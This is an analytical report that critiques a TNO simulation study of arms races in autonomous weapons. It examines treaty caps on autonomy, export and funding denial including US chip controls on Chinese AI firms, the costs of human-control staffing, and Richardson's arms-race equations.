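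Several sentences in the thesis contradict its table. The table shows arms races in 24 per cent of runs with the early cap and 40 per cent without any policy, but Wilmes refers to "slightly more arms races" with the cap. The hegemon's defeats in races fall from 304 per 1,000 runs without a policy to 216 with the early cap, 255 with the midway cap and 288 with the adapting cap, but she writes that it loses more races under a cap. Her abstract adds that the hegemon now also loses the runs without a race, but it wins 48 to 50 per cent of them, much as before.

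Elsewhere she writes that with a cap the hegemon wins only "a third of the times" and loses twice as often as without one. It cannot lose twice as often, because it already loses about 60 per cent of runs without a policy. The win figure seems to be an unweighted average. With the midway cap, the hegemon wins 15 per cent of runs with a race and 50 per cent of runs without one, which average to 32.5 per cent, or 33 per cent as she reports it. The same method reproduces her overall figures for the hegemon's denial strategies. But the midway cap leaves more than twice as many runs without a race as with one, so the correctly weighted figure is 39.5 per cent.

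In their article, Wilmes and van Waas report a single "regulation" policy, with races in 29 per cent of runs. The hegemon wins 12 per cent of those races and 49 per cent of the other runs. These figures match the plain averages of the three caps (28.7, 11.7 and 49.3), so they don't describe any treaty the model simulated. They also report that the hegemon wins 12 per cent of races no matter when the cap begins, but the thesis has 15 per cent for the midway cap. A plain average of the three types of race would also explain why the article's baseline is 26 per cent rather than the thesis's 24.

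The article says that a cap removes about a quarter of the races on average, which hides the effect of timing. The early cap removes two-fifths of them and the adapting cap only a fifth. The thesis's table is probably the best guide, because the article's averages agree with it and Wilmes credits the early cap with 40 per cent fewer races in another passage.

### Limiting numbers as well

If a cap on autonomy pushes nations to build more systems, one remedy is to limit both autonomy and numbers. Wilmes discusses this idea but didn't simulate it. She doubts that a limit on numbers would work, because autonomous systems have so many uses and armies can quickly adapt civilian products, as they have in Ukraine. Negotiators would have to decide, for example, whether a shop-bought quadcopter counts if it can carry a grenade.

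In the TNO model, a joint limit would almost certainly reduce the number of races, simply because a strict ceiling would forbid the large orders that make spending jump. Testing different ceilings would be more informative. A ceiling of 5,000 systems for each nation, the most that the hegemon can have at the start, would give the rising nation room to catch up, while a freeze at the starting numbers would make the hegemon's lead permanent.

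Cold War history suggests how nations might respond to such offers. *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how Soviet leaders rejected early proposals that would have preserved the American lead in nuclear weapons. Negotiations made more progress once the two sides were close to numerical parity. American officials then favoured limits on quantity because they expected to win on quality. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers but allowed more accurate warheads, and several of them on each missile. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, privately told President Nixon that the United States could stay ahead because its technology was far better. The treaty restricted numbers but not quality, which is the reverse of the TNO cap.

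The START I treaty of 1991 came closer to a joint limit because it covered the size of missiles as well as their number. The Soviet Union had to dismantle half of its heavy intercontinental missiles and cut the total weight its missiles could carry by nearly half. The United States had no heavy missiles, didn't have to make similar cuts, and kept its advantage in accuracy. A treaty that limited the number and autonomy of drones would likewise let nations compete on range, sensors and payload.

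Maurer wants American officials to use arms control for competitive advantage, so he has a reason to emphasise the cases where it worked, though he acknowledges that larger Soviet missiles offset American improvements for a time. A hegemon that followed his advice and expected to keep its lead in AI would offer a limit on numbers and resist one on autonomy. The rising nation might well want the opposite. Limiting both could be easier to agree on than limiting either alone, because each side would get the restriction it wants in return for accepting the one it dislikes.

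### Allowing only defensive weapons

Wilmes also suggests a treaty that would allow autonomous weapons only for defence. She couldn't test it because each simulated nation treats all of its rival's autonomous systems as a threat, whatever their purpose. To test it, a modeller would have to distinguish, say, drones that intercept missiles from drones that attack troops, and estimate how threatening each kind looks to the other side.

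An early diagram of the model did distinguish between defensive and offensive systems. Defensive systems increased the rival's sense of threat less than offensive ones did, but the rival still responded with new offensive weapons to get past them. Real governments have worried about defensive weapons too. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted systems for shooting down incoming missiles. According to Maurer, the United States benefited from the limit because Soviet work on missile defence was advancing rapidly, while Congress refused to pay for an American system on a comparable scale.

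A defence-only rule would therefore probably calm a rivalry less than its name suggests, and much would depend on how negotiators defined defence. They could more easily define a weapon by its range or by where it is based. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used both criteria to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. But it did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and Maurer reports that the United States made rapid progress on those while both sides dismantled the ones on land. A ban on long-range autonomous drones launched from land could similarly shift the competition to drones launched at sea.

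## Do export limits and other forms of denial slow the race?

A cap on autonomy requires the rival's agreement. A hegemon that can't get that agreement, or doesn't want it, may try to hold its rival back alone, and Wilmes gives it three strategies for doing so. The "quality" strategy cuts off skilled staff and critical components. Without the staff, the rising nation can't make its new weapons as autonomous as it wants, and without the components, the weapons are less sophisticated. The funding strategy cuts off money for autonomous systems, so the rising nation can't buy more of them. The combined strategy does both.

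The hegemon cuts the funding only when the rising nation has as many autonomous systems as it does, and it cuts off staff and components only when it perceives that the rising nation's systems perform as well as its own.

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races the hegemon wins | Runs without a race that the hegemon wins | Overall win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 40% | 24% | 50% | 39.6% |
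| Deny staff and components ("quality") | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41.4% |
| Deny funding | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66.0% |
| Deny both (combined) | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85.2% |

The overall win share again weights the hegemon's two win rates by how common each kind of run is.

### Cutting off technology

Export limits resemble the quality strategy, which has the smallest effect. That strategy reduced races from 40 to 35 per cent of runs, a drop only slightly larger than chance could produce with 1,000 runs. Races were rarer still under all three treaty caps. The quality strategy also raised the hegemon's overall win share by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance. These results probably overstate the effect of an export ban, because the quality strategy also deprives the rival of scientists, and Wilmes didn't test a ban on components alone.

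Both publications make it easy to miss how little denying technology alone helps in the model. Wilmes writes that the quality strategy leads to 30 per cent fewer races, but her table shows only about an eighth fewer. In her summary she recommends restricting the opponent's technological development, and Wilmes and van Waas call this "an effective strategy under most conditions" in their abstract. But their article gives results only for denying technology and money together, so its readers can't see the effect of denying technology alone.

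Timing probably explains part of the weak result. Races in the model escalate when the rising nation approaches the hegemon in quality, but the hegemon cuts off technology only when its rival has caught up. By then the hegemon may already be buying heavily. The rising nation also keeps the good systems it has and can still buy as many new ones as it can afford. Wilmes compares this to the problem with the treaty caps, where nations that can't compete in quality compete in numbers.

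Staffing costs can even start a race. Under the combined strategy, the rising nation alone drives about 46 per cent of the remaining races, compared with 13 per cent without any policy. In about 7 per cent of runs, its defence spending jumps roughly four years into the simulation, if the time steps on Wilmes's graph are the model's own. She attributes the jump to the cost of training the extra staff that less autonomous weapons need. This is plausible, but the early date is puzzling because the rising nation's weapons start out less autonomous than the hegemon's, so the restriction shouldn't usually apply so soon.

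### Cutting off money

Denying funding alone cuts arms races from 40 to 14 per cent of runs, and denying technology as well removes only another four points. But the two strategies reinforce each other in helping the hegemon win. Denying technology adds about 2 points to the hegemon's overall win share when the rival still has money, and 19 points when it doesn't. This makes sense because a rival without money can't make up for worse drones by buying more of them.

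Some of the drop in races follows almost by definition, because Wilmes counts a race when defence spending jumps, and a nation that has lost its funding can't spend much more. A real government in that position might feel just as threatened and spend the money on something else, such as missiles or cyberattacks, but the model would show no race.

The funding strategy works much like a ceiling on the number of the rising nation's weapons, set at the size of the hegemon's fleet. In one run that Wilmes plots for the combined strategy, the rising nation's fleet grows until it overtakes the hegemon's, and the hegemon cuts the funding. After a delay, the fleet shrinks because old systems retire and nothing replaces them. Once it is smaller than the hegemon's, the hegemon lifts the restriction and the rising nation starts to rebuild. The fleet rises and falls four times in 30 years.

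These swings are typical of a control system with long delays. Systems already on order can keep arriving after funding stops, and new orders take years to arrive after it resumes. The hegemon's defence spending falls throughout the run while the rising nation's rises steeply twice, so only the rising nation drives what counts as a race in the model. The rising nation also wins, which Wilmes attributes to the hegemon being slow to act against the quality of its rival's weapons.

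The winner is determined in year 30, so in a run like this the result may depend on whether that year falls at a high point or a low one. Wilmes didn't vary the trigger, but an earlier one might help the hegemon more. If the hegemon cut the funding when the rival's fleet reached 80 per cent of its own, for example, it would keep a margin for the systems still on order.

Wilmes and van Waas give a disinformation campaign as an example of how one government could cut another's defence budget. The hegemon spreads stories that the rising nation is building "killer robots" that will kill civilians at random, and voters or protesters in the rising nation push their government to stop. Their real-world example is the Russian troll factories that tried to influence the 2016 American election. But those campaigns tried to sway voters, which is much less than stopping a rival's weapons programme on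 the day its fleet matches the hegemon's.

Wilmes and van Waas acknowledge that censorship could defeat such a campaign. This is a serious problem, because they suggest that authoritarian states such as China face less pressure to keep humans in control, and those states are also the most likely to censor. As a fallback, the hegemon could persuade other countries to stop selling the rising nation the relevant technology, but that is an export limit, which barely works in the model.

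Ways to deny a rival skilled staff range from job offers to murder. After the Second World War, the United States recruited German rocket scientists through Operation Paperclip. Wilmes and van Waas also mention the assassinations of the rocket scientist Gerald Bull in 1990 and, more recently, of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Wilmes calls killing scientists the "most brutal and least ethical" method. The model treats a job offer and an assassination as having the same effect, and it doesn't include any resentment from the rival.

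### When both nations deny each other

Wilmes also let the rising nation retaliate with the combined strategy. When each nation cuts off the other's money, staff and components, no run ends in an arms race, and the hegemon wins 97 per cent of runs.

There are no races because the simulation assumes that denial always works. Each nation can stop the other's budget from growing, so neither budget grows by 50 per cent in five years. Wilmes writes that this "is to be expected". She attributes the hegemon's wins to its head start, which she says usually brings it victory when there is no race. But without any policy, the hegemon wins only half of the runs without a race, so the head start can't be the whole explanation.

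A likelier explanation is that mutual denial nearly freezes the two nations where they began. Drawing both starting fleets evenly from Wilmes's ranges gives the hegemon the larger fleet about 98 per cent of the time, and its weapons are always at least as autonomous as the rising nation's. A complete freeze would therefore give the hegemon nearly the same record as mutual denial does. The match may be partly a coincidence, because Wilmes links the rising nation's few wins to staffing needs, not to its starting fleet.

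The model also leaves out the most obvious danger of mutual sabotage, which is that an attack makes the target feel less safe. Each nation in the model decides how many weapons it wants by looking at its rival's weapons and personnel, so an attack on its budget or scientists doesn't make it want more. Wilmes expects that tensions would almost certainly worsen if a nation's interference were discovered. Wilmes and van Waas recommend that both nations disrupt each other if the aim is fewer races, but add that the consequences could outweigh the benefits. Because the model omits so much, the 97 per cent figure is very weak evidence of what would happen if two real states sabotaged each other.

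The results weaken quickly if denial can fail. If the combined strategy worked fully in half of the runs and had no effect in the others, races would occur in about 25 per cent of runs instead of 10, and the hegemon's overall win share would be about 62 per cent instead of 85. If the embargo worked but the disinformation never did, the results would be those of the quality strategy, with races in 35 per cent of runs and a win share of 41 per cent.

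### American controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, which gives some idea of how completely a country can be denied a technology in practice. These controls cover both military and civilian AI, so they only indirectly test a policy against autonomous weapons.

For four years, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which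 is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach it.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips that go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might end up in China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026), the bureau of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

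Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, responded within days by abandoning a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule is only weeks old, and the longer gap is the company's expectation rather than a measured effect.

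The same report shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the chip rule. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The chip rule could delay the release further, into 2027. Someone who looked only at the release date might attribute the delay to the chip rule, even though it began before the rule did.

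### Leaks and exceptions

The American controls have been slower and much leakier than denial in the TNO model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, using others in Thailand, and distilling Anthropic's Fable model. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that the company had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

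Other access to chips was legal. Just before the new rule, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was trying to use Nvidia chips in European data centres, which American law then allowed. The United States also permits some direct sales. In January, the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, published licence conditions that let exporters ship certain chips to China and Macau as long as the total is no more than half of what American customers receive of the same product.

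Even exporters have had trouble keeping track of the rules. They have needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' branches abroad since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* describes guidance from May 2026 to clarify that this requirement still applied. A year before that guidance, the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce a different set of chip rules.

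Export controls can raise a rival's costs or limit how much it can buy even when some chips get through. If Moonshot did get banned chips, it presumably couldn't legally buy anything as good at home. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which is evidence of such a shortage. The controls probably widened that gap, but they don't explain all of it, since American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres.

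Denial also costs the side that imposes it, but the TNO model includes no such cost. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that licence requirements on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, left the company with a charge of several billion dollars for unsold stock.

### How far behind is China?

The most common measure of Chinese progress is the lag behind the best American models. Raschka calculated this lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each one, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

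The lag seems to be longer for hacking, which is closer to military use. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported a lag of six to seven months for Z.AI's GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the open-weight lag on offensive cyber tasks at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap therefore narrowed while the controls were in force.

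The remaining gap of three to seven months doesn't show whether the controls worked, because we don't know how far behind China would be without them. It might have drawn level, or it might be just as far behind for other reasons. In Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date, about three months further back than Kimi, even though the controls don't restrict Amazon's access to chips.

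A company may also stay close behind a rival with far less computing power by learning from the rival's answers, which is known as distillation, but it would fall back if it lost access to those answers. The lag between the best models doesn't show how many copies a country can run at once, which is where a shortage of chips may hurt most.

Still, the lag gives a sense of how much Moonshot's expected slowdown would matter. By Raschka's measure, a model's lag grows by a day every day until the company releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If every new model were 64 days behind at release, a company would be about five months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and about eight months behind if it released one every year. The average lag would be longer still if the company also had too little computing power to get within 64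 days at each release.

A three-month delay in AI would matter a great deal to an AI company but less to a fleet of drones, at least on the TNO model's assumptions, where procurement alone takes 2 to 10 years. Other things being equal, it would push back the rising nation's autonomy trajectory by about three months over a 30-year run.

### How a rival adapts

A nation that can't buy the best chips has reason to do more with worse ones. Jin and colleagues find signs of this in Chinese research, which shifted after the controls of October 2022 towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models or adjusting only a small part of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with an earlier version of the controls. When Z.AI's larger model was late, the company released GLM-5.4 instead. It has 750 billion parameters, but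 Z.AI says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers copied public code for language models, as a sign that they were building on open software. Around major American policy events, the weekly average rose by 0.143 copies per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The researchers interpret this as a move towards technology that foreign governments can't cut off.

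The timing fits that reading but doesn't establish that the controls caused the change. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and interest in language models surged everywhere. Chinese policy had also favoured open software since before the controls. The comparison with American developers reduces this problem, but it can't rule out that Chinese developers were simply catching up from a lower base.

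The TNO model has no adaptation of this kind. When the hegemon cuts off staff and components, the rising nation can hire more operators or buy more weapons, but it can't develop its own chips or find a cheaper way to reach the same autonomy. Adding this would probably make the quality strategy look even weaker over 30 years, though the strategy might still give the hegemon some extra time in the first few.

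### From data centres to drones

Chip controls mainly target the large data centres that train and run AI models. A drone needs only a few chips, and many of them are ordinary commercial parts, so they are easier to smuggle and harder to trace. Wilmes and van Waas give the example of Dutch microchips in the Iranian drones that Russia has used against Ukraine. This shows that parts can get past an embargo, but not how many did, what the buyers paid, or how many more drones Russia would have had if the parts had been freely available.

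Software is even harder to withhold once someone has published it. AISI points out that developers can't recall an open-weight model once it's released and that users can remove its safeguards. A state that can't train a leading model could download Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo and adapt it, although large language models aren't built to pilot drones. Export limits may therefore restrict how much AI a military can run in its data centres more than how autonomous its individual weapons become.

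Nobody seems to have published a quantitative model of how chip controls affect a rival's weapons. Researchers could start with the TNO model and replace its on-off embargo with one that lets some components through, has a cost for the nation imposing it, and accounts for growth in the rival's domestic supply. They could then increase the leakage step by step to find where denial stops making a difference.

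## Does a nation that insists on human control fall behind?

A national rule on human control restrains only the side that adopts it, so that side can lose its lead. In the TNO model, the hegemon loses its lead because stricter ethics require it to employ more people for each weapon.

The hegemon has a base requirement of 0.5 to 10 operators per system, compared with 0.01 to 2 for the rising nation, and it needs more operators per system in about 94 per cent of runs. It also trains them for longer and pays them more, at $50,000 to $250,000 per person compared with $10,000 to $100,000 for the rising nation.

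Wilmes finds that the hegemon generally needs more operators than usual in the arms races that the rising nation wins. This is also true of the 3 per cent of runs that the rising nation wins when both nations sabotage each other's programmes. The hegemon can't spend the money for operators on drones, so the rising nation gets a larger fleet for the same budget. The rising nation also sees the extra operators as a threat and orders more drones, so a rule meant as restraint affects it like a build-up.

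Wilmes and van Waas conclude that if the hegemon's standards seriously hold it back, "a reconsideration of those standards may be advisable", though the hegemon should weigh this against the damage to its reputation. They also suggest that a third party could encourage the rising nation to raise its own standards, which would also close the gap. They didn't simulate either option.

The link between operators and defeat is probably real within the model. The software draws the number of operators independently of the other starting values, so hidden differences between runs are less of a problem here than in the comparison of runs with and without a race. But neither publication gives the size of the effect, such as how many more runs the hegemon would win with two operators per system than with five. The 3 per cent of runs under mutual sabotage is also only about 30 runs. Wilmes raises the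 possibility that lower standards would let the hegemon "always win". That is too strong, because her own results show that the hegemon also needs fast procurement to win a race.

More oddly, the staffing assumption doesn't limit what the machine may decide. The hegemon's new weapons still become as autonomous as its AI allows, and the strict standard only increases the number of people who work on them. A real rule would more likely hold the weapon at level 5 and let the army decide how many people that takes.

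### What a billion dollars buys

A simple example shows how much staffing can matter. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the model's results. Suppose a nation spends $1 billion a year on drones, and the hardware for each drone costs $100,000 a year.

| Operators per drone | Yearly cost per operator | Yearly cost per drone | Drones for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $150,000 | $850,000 | about 1,180 |
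| 5 | $50,000 | $350,000 | about 2,860 |
| 1 | $150,000 | $250,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $150,000 | about 6,670 |

The hegemon in the first row has less than a fifth as many drones as the rising nation in the last. If it drops to one operator per drone, it can afford 4,000, or 3.4 times as many as before. It still has 40 per cent fewer than its rival because it pays higher wages, a gap that changing its ethics would not close. The TNO model raises and lowers staffing and wages together, so some of the shortfall that appears to come from human control may come from higher wages.

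A rich country also has more to spend. To match its rival, a hegemon with five operators per drone needs about 5.7 times the rival's budget. If both nations spend the same share of GDP on drones, and GDP and growth are at the midpoints of the model's ranges, the hegemon can afford this for about ten years, until its rival's economy has grown too large. With one operator per drone, it needs only 1.7 times the rival's budget, which it has for the full 30 years.

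The result depends heavily on the drones being cheap. If each drone cost $1 million a year instead of $100,000, cutting the operators from five to one would increase the hegemon's fleet by only about half. Strict staffing is therefore a much bigger handicap for small drones than for large unmanned aircraft or ships.

Human control may also take fewer than five operators per drone, or even less than one. If drones spend most of their time waiting or searching, one person could approve attacks for several of them. With one operator for every five drones, the hegemon in the example could afford about 7,690 drones, more than its rival, while a person still approved every attack. This works only if the drones don't all find targets at once, because the operator would then have a queue of decisions and a few seconds for each.

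Armies have good practical reasons to want fewer people. Wilmes reports that the Dutch armed forces hope autonomous systems will let them do three times as much with a third of the personnel. An army that can't fill its vacancies may struggle to meet a staffing rule, whatever wage it offers.

### The missing benefits

The TNO model includes the disadvantages of human control but none of its benefits. An operator never prevents a mistake. There are no accidents, misidentified targets or attacks that unintentionally start a war, and allies and voters never lose trust in a weapon. The hegemon can therefore only do worse by keeping more people in control. The model can give an idea of how large the disadvantages are, but it can't support advice to give up human control.

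Suppose the hegemon has to choose between 1,180 drones with close human control and 4,000 with little, and each drone attacks once. Suppose also that 5 per cent of attacks hit the wrong target with close control, and 15 per cent with little. (These error rates are invented too.) The larger fleet then makes 3,400 correct hits and 600 wrong ones, while the smaller makes about 1,120 correct hits and 59 wrong ones. The larger fleet is far better if a wrong hit merely wastes a drone, but the smaller is better if a wrong hit does more than about four times as much harm as a correct hit does good.

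That ratio could be well below four when the targets are enemy drones over open sea, and far above four when they are vehicles in a crowded city. If a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers, the number of correct hits the larger fleet makes hardly matters, yet the TNO model in effect sets the harm from mistaken attacks at zero.

The model adds to the bias by assigning an equal gain to each step up the autonomy scale, so a drone at level 10 gets twice as much from its autonomy as one at level 5. If most of the military value comes from software that finds targets and suggests what to do, a nation that stops at level 5 gives up much less than the model implies. In other situations it may give up more. An operator can't approve a drone's strike if the enemy has jammed its radio link, and a ship under attack by dozens of missiles may not have time for a person to approve each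 shot. Wilmes notes that effectiveness depends greatly on the weapon's purpose, but the model has only one kind of autonomous system.

### How much approval achieves

The case for human control also depends on whether operators catch the machine's mistakes. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near Iraq's border with Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they based their decision mostly on what the system showed them.

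In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

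Both cases show that a person's approval can add very little when there is no time to look for other information. They don't show how many mistakes operators prevent, because called-off strikes are rarely reported. Lavender recommended targets and didn't fire weapons, so its error rate can't be used to estimate an autonomous drone's.

This weakens the argument for human control as armies often practise it, but it gives the TNO model little support. The model measures a nation's standards by counting operators, so five people who all look at the same screen for 20 seconds would count as a stricter standard than one person with ten minutes and a second source of information. The single operator could easily be both cheaper and safer, but would take longer. The model doesn't include that extra time, since its delays are in months and years.

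### American rules

The United States has the best-known national policy on autonomous weapons, and it is looser than the hegemon's standard in the model. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, updates a 2012 policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some of them, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle.

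The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't set a number of operators. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, it said the policy did not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A weapon at level 7 or above is therefore allowed if it passes the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and found that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

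A nation's rules may also depend on what its rivals do. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some senior military leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In the TNO model, by contrast, each nation's base staffing requirement stays the same for 30 years. Wilmes acknowledges that governments in a hurry might disregard their own standards. If they did, the hegemon would lose fewer races because it had too few drones, but its rule would protect people least when the rivalry was most intense.

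On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again, and ordered a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the details.

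The memorandum doesn't clearly require either stricter or looser control. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the update's aim as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. This is compatible both with a commander approving every attack and with one sending out a thousand drones and letting them choose their targets. The memorandum also calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. Under such contracts, an AI company with stricter views on human control than the government couldn't enforce them by switching off its software without that approval.

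Testing is a more obvious gap. The 2023 directive requires realistic tests of hardware and software, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. Without good tests, a government can't know how often a weapon picks the wrong target, and it needs that number to decide how many operators are worth paying for. Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had backed some, but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

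Practice can be looser than policy. In October, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a congressional watchdog's report in which officials said that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, so this doesn't show that anyone has broken the directive. But it does suggest that a nation's published standards are a poor guide to how many people it keeps in control.

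Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A nation with such weapons could insist on human approval in peacetime and lift that rule with an order on the first day of a war. It would have to pay for operators in the meantime, but it wouldn't be stuck with less capable drones. Its rival would know the rule could be lifted, and might not be reassured by it.

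### What is known of China's rules

In the TNO model, Wilmes and van Waas assume that the rising nation has laxer standards, and they have China in mind. Their evidence that China's standards are laxer is thin, because they rely on their own suggestion that authoritarian states face less pressure and don't cite any Chinese military rule.

China doesn't seem to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In its clearest public statement, a paper submitted to United Nations talks in 2022, China called some autonomous weapons unacceptable. The traits it listed for such weapons include a complete lack of human control throughout the task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. On a strict reading, a drone that chose its own targets would be acceptable as long as somebody could call it back. That standard is looser than level 5, as is the American one, and a diplomatic paper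 may not reflect what Chinese commanders tell their troops.

Less public pressure doesn't necessarily mean less control. The Communist Party considers its command of the armed forces very important, and it may be as reluctant as American generals to have weapons that act without orders. If the Chinese army kept as many operators per drone as the American one, most of the hegemon's handicap in the budget example would disappear. Only the difference in wages would remain, and that would shrink as Chinese incomes rose.

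## Does slower reaction calm the race?

Caps, embargoes and staffing rules all act on what a nation builds, buys or fields. A mediator could instead try to change how governments respond to each other. Wilmes and van Waas recommend that a third party ease tensions so that the two nations react less quickly to each other's build-ups. Whether that would help depends on what "less quickly" means, and Richardson's equations are the simplest way to see why.

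### Richardson's equations

Richardson's full model has one equation for each nation:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The arsenals are *x* and *y*. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each nation reacts to its rival's weapons, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it. The grievances, *g* and *h*, are negative if the nations are on good terms. For example, if *k* = 0.4 and *g* = 1, the first nation would, without restraint, add one weapon a year plus 0.4 for each weapon its rival has.

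The arsenals stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero. For the first nation, this gives *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so each extra weapon its rival holds raises its target by *k*/*a*. Each extra weapon it buys then raises its rival's target by *l*/*b*. The arsenals settle if the product of these reactions, (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*), is below 1, as with the two neighbours' drone fleets in the security dilemma. This stability condition is usually written *ab* > *kl*, meaning that the nations' restraint (*a* and *b*) must outweigh their fear (*k* and *l*).

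Suppose the two nations are identical, with *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 1. If *k* is less than *a*, both arsenals settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*), which is 5 weapons when *k* = 0.3 and 10 when *k* = 0.4. When *k* = 0.6, the arsenals grow without limit. Starting from nothing, each nation has about 17 weapons after 10 years and 190 after 30.

These figures don't describe any real country. Richardson didn't specify exactly what *x* and *y* measure, which, according to Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, let researchers apply the equations in many contexts but also meant that nobody could test them without adding an interpretation. They are still useful for sorting policies by what they change:

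| Policy | Main effect in the equations |
|---|---|
| Cap on autonomy | Lowers *k* and *l* if less autonomous weapons look less threatening |
| Limit on numbers | Puts a ceiling on *x* and *y*, which the equations don't have |
| Limit on spending | Raises *a* and *b* |
| Export ban on the second nation | Raises *b*, but may also raise *h* |
| Settlement of a dispute | Lowers *g* and *h* |
| Better information about the rival | Lowers *k* and *l* if the nations overestimate each other |

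Settling disputes works well only if the rivalry is already stable. With *k* = 0.4, halving the grievances cuts both arsenals from 10 to 5, as much as lowering *k* to 0.3. With *k* = 0.6, halving the grievances also halves the arsenals at any given date, but the arsenals still grow without limit. Only milder reactions or more restraint can stop that growth.

Misperception can make the arsenals much larger. If one of the two nations that settle at 10 overestimates its rival's arsenal by 25 per cent, the largest error in the TNO model, it reacts as if its *k* were 0.5, and the arsenals settle at 20 and 18. If both make the same error, fear exactly cancels restraint and the arsenals never settle.

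### What marks the runs with a race

The TNO results on misperception are similar. In the rule that Wilmes found with PRIM, arms races are associated with short reaction times in both nations and a rising nation that overestimates the hegemon's fleet.

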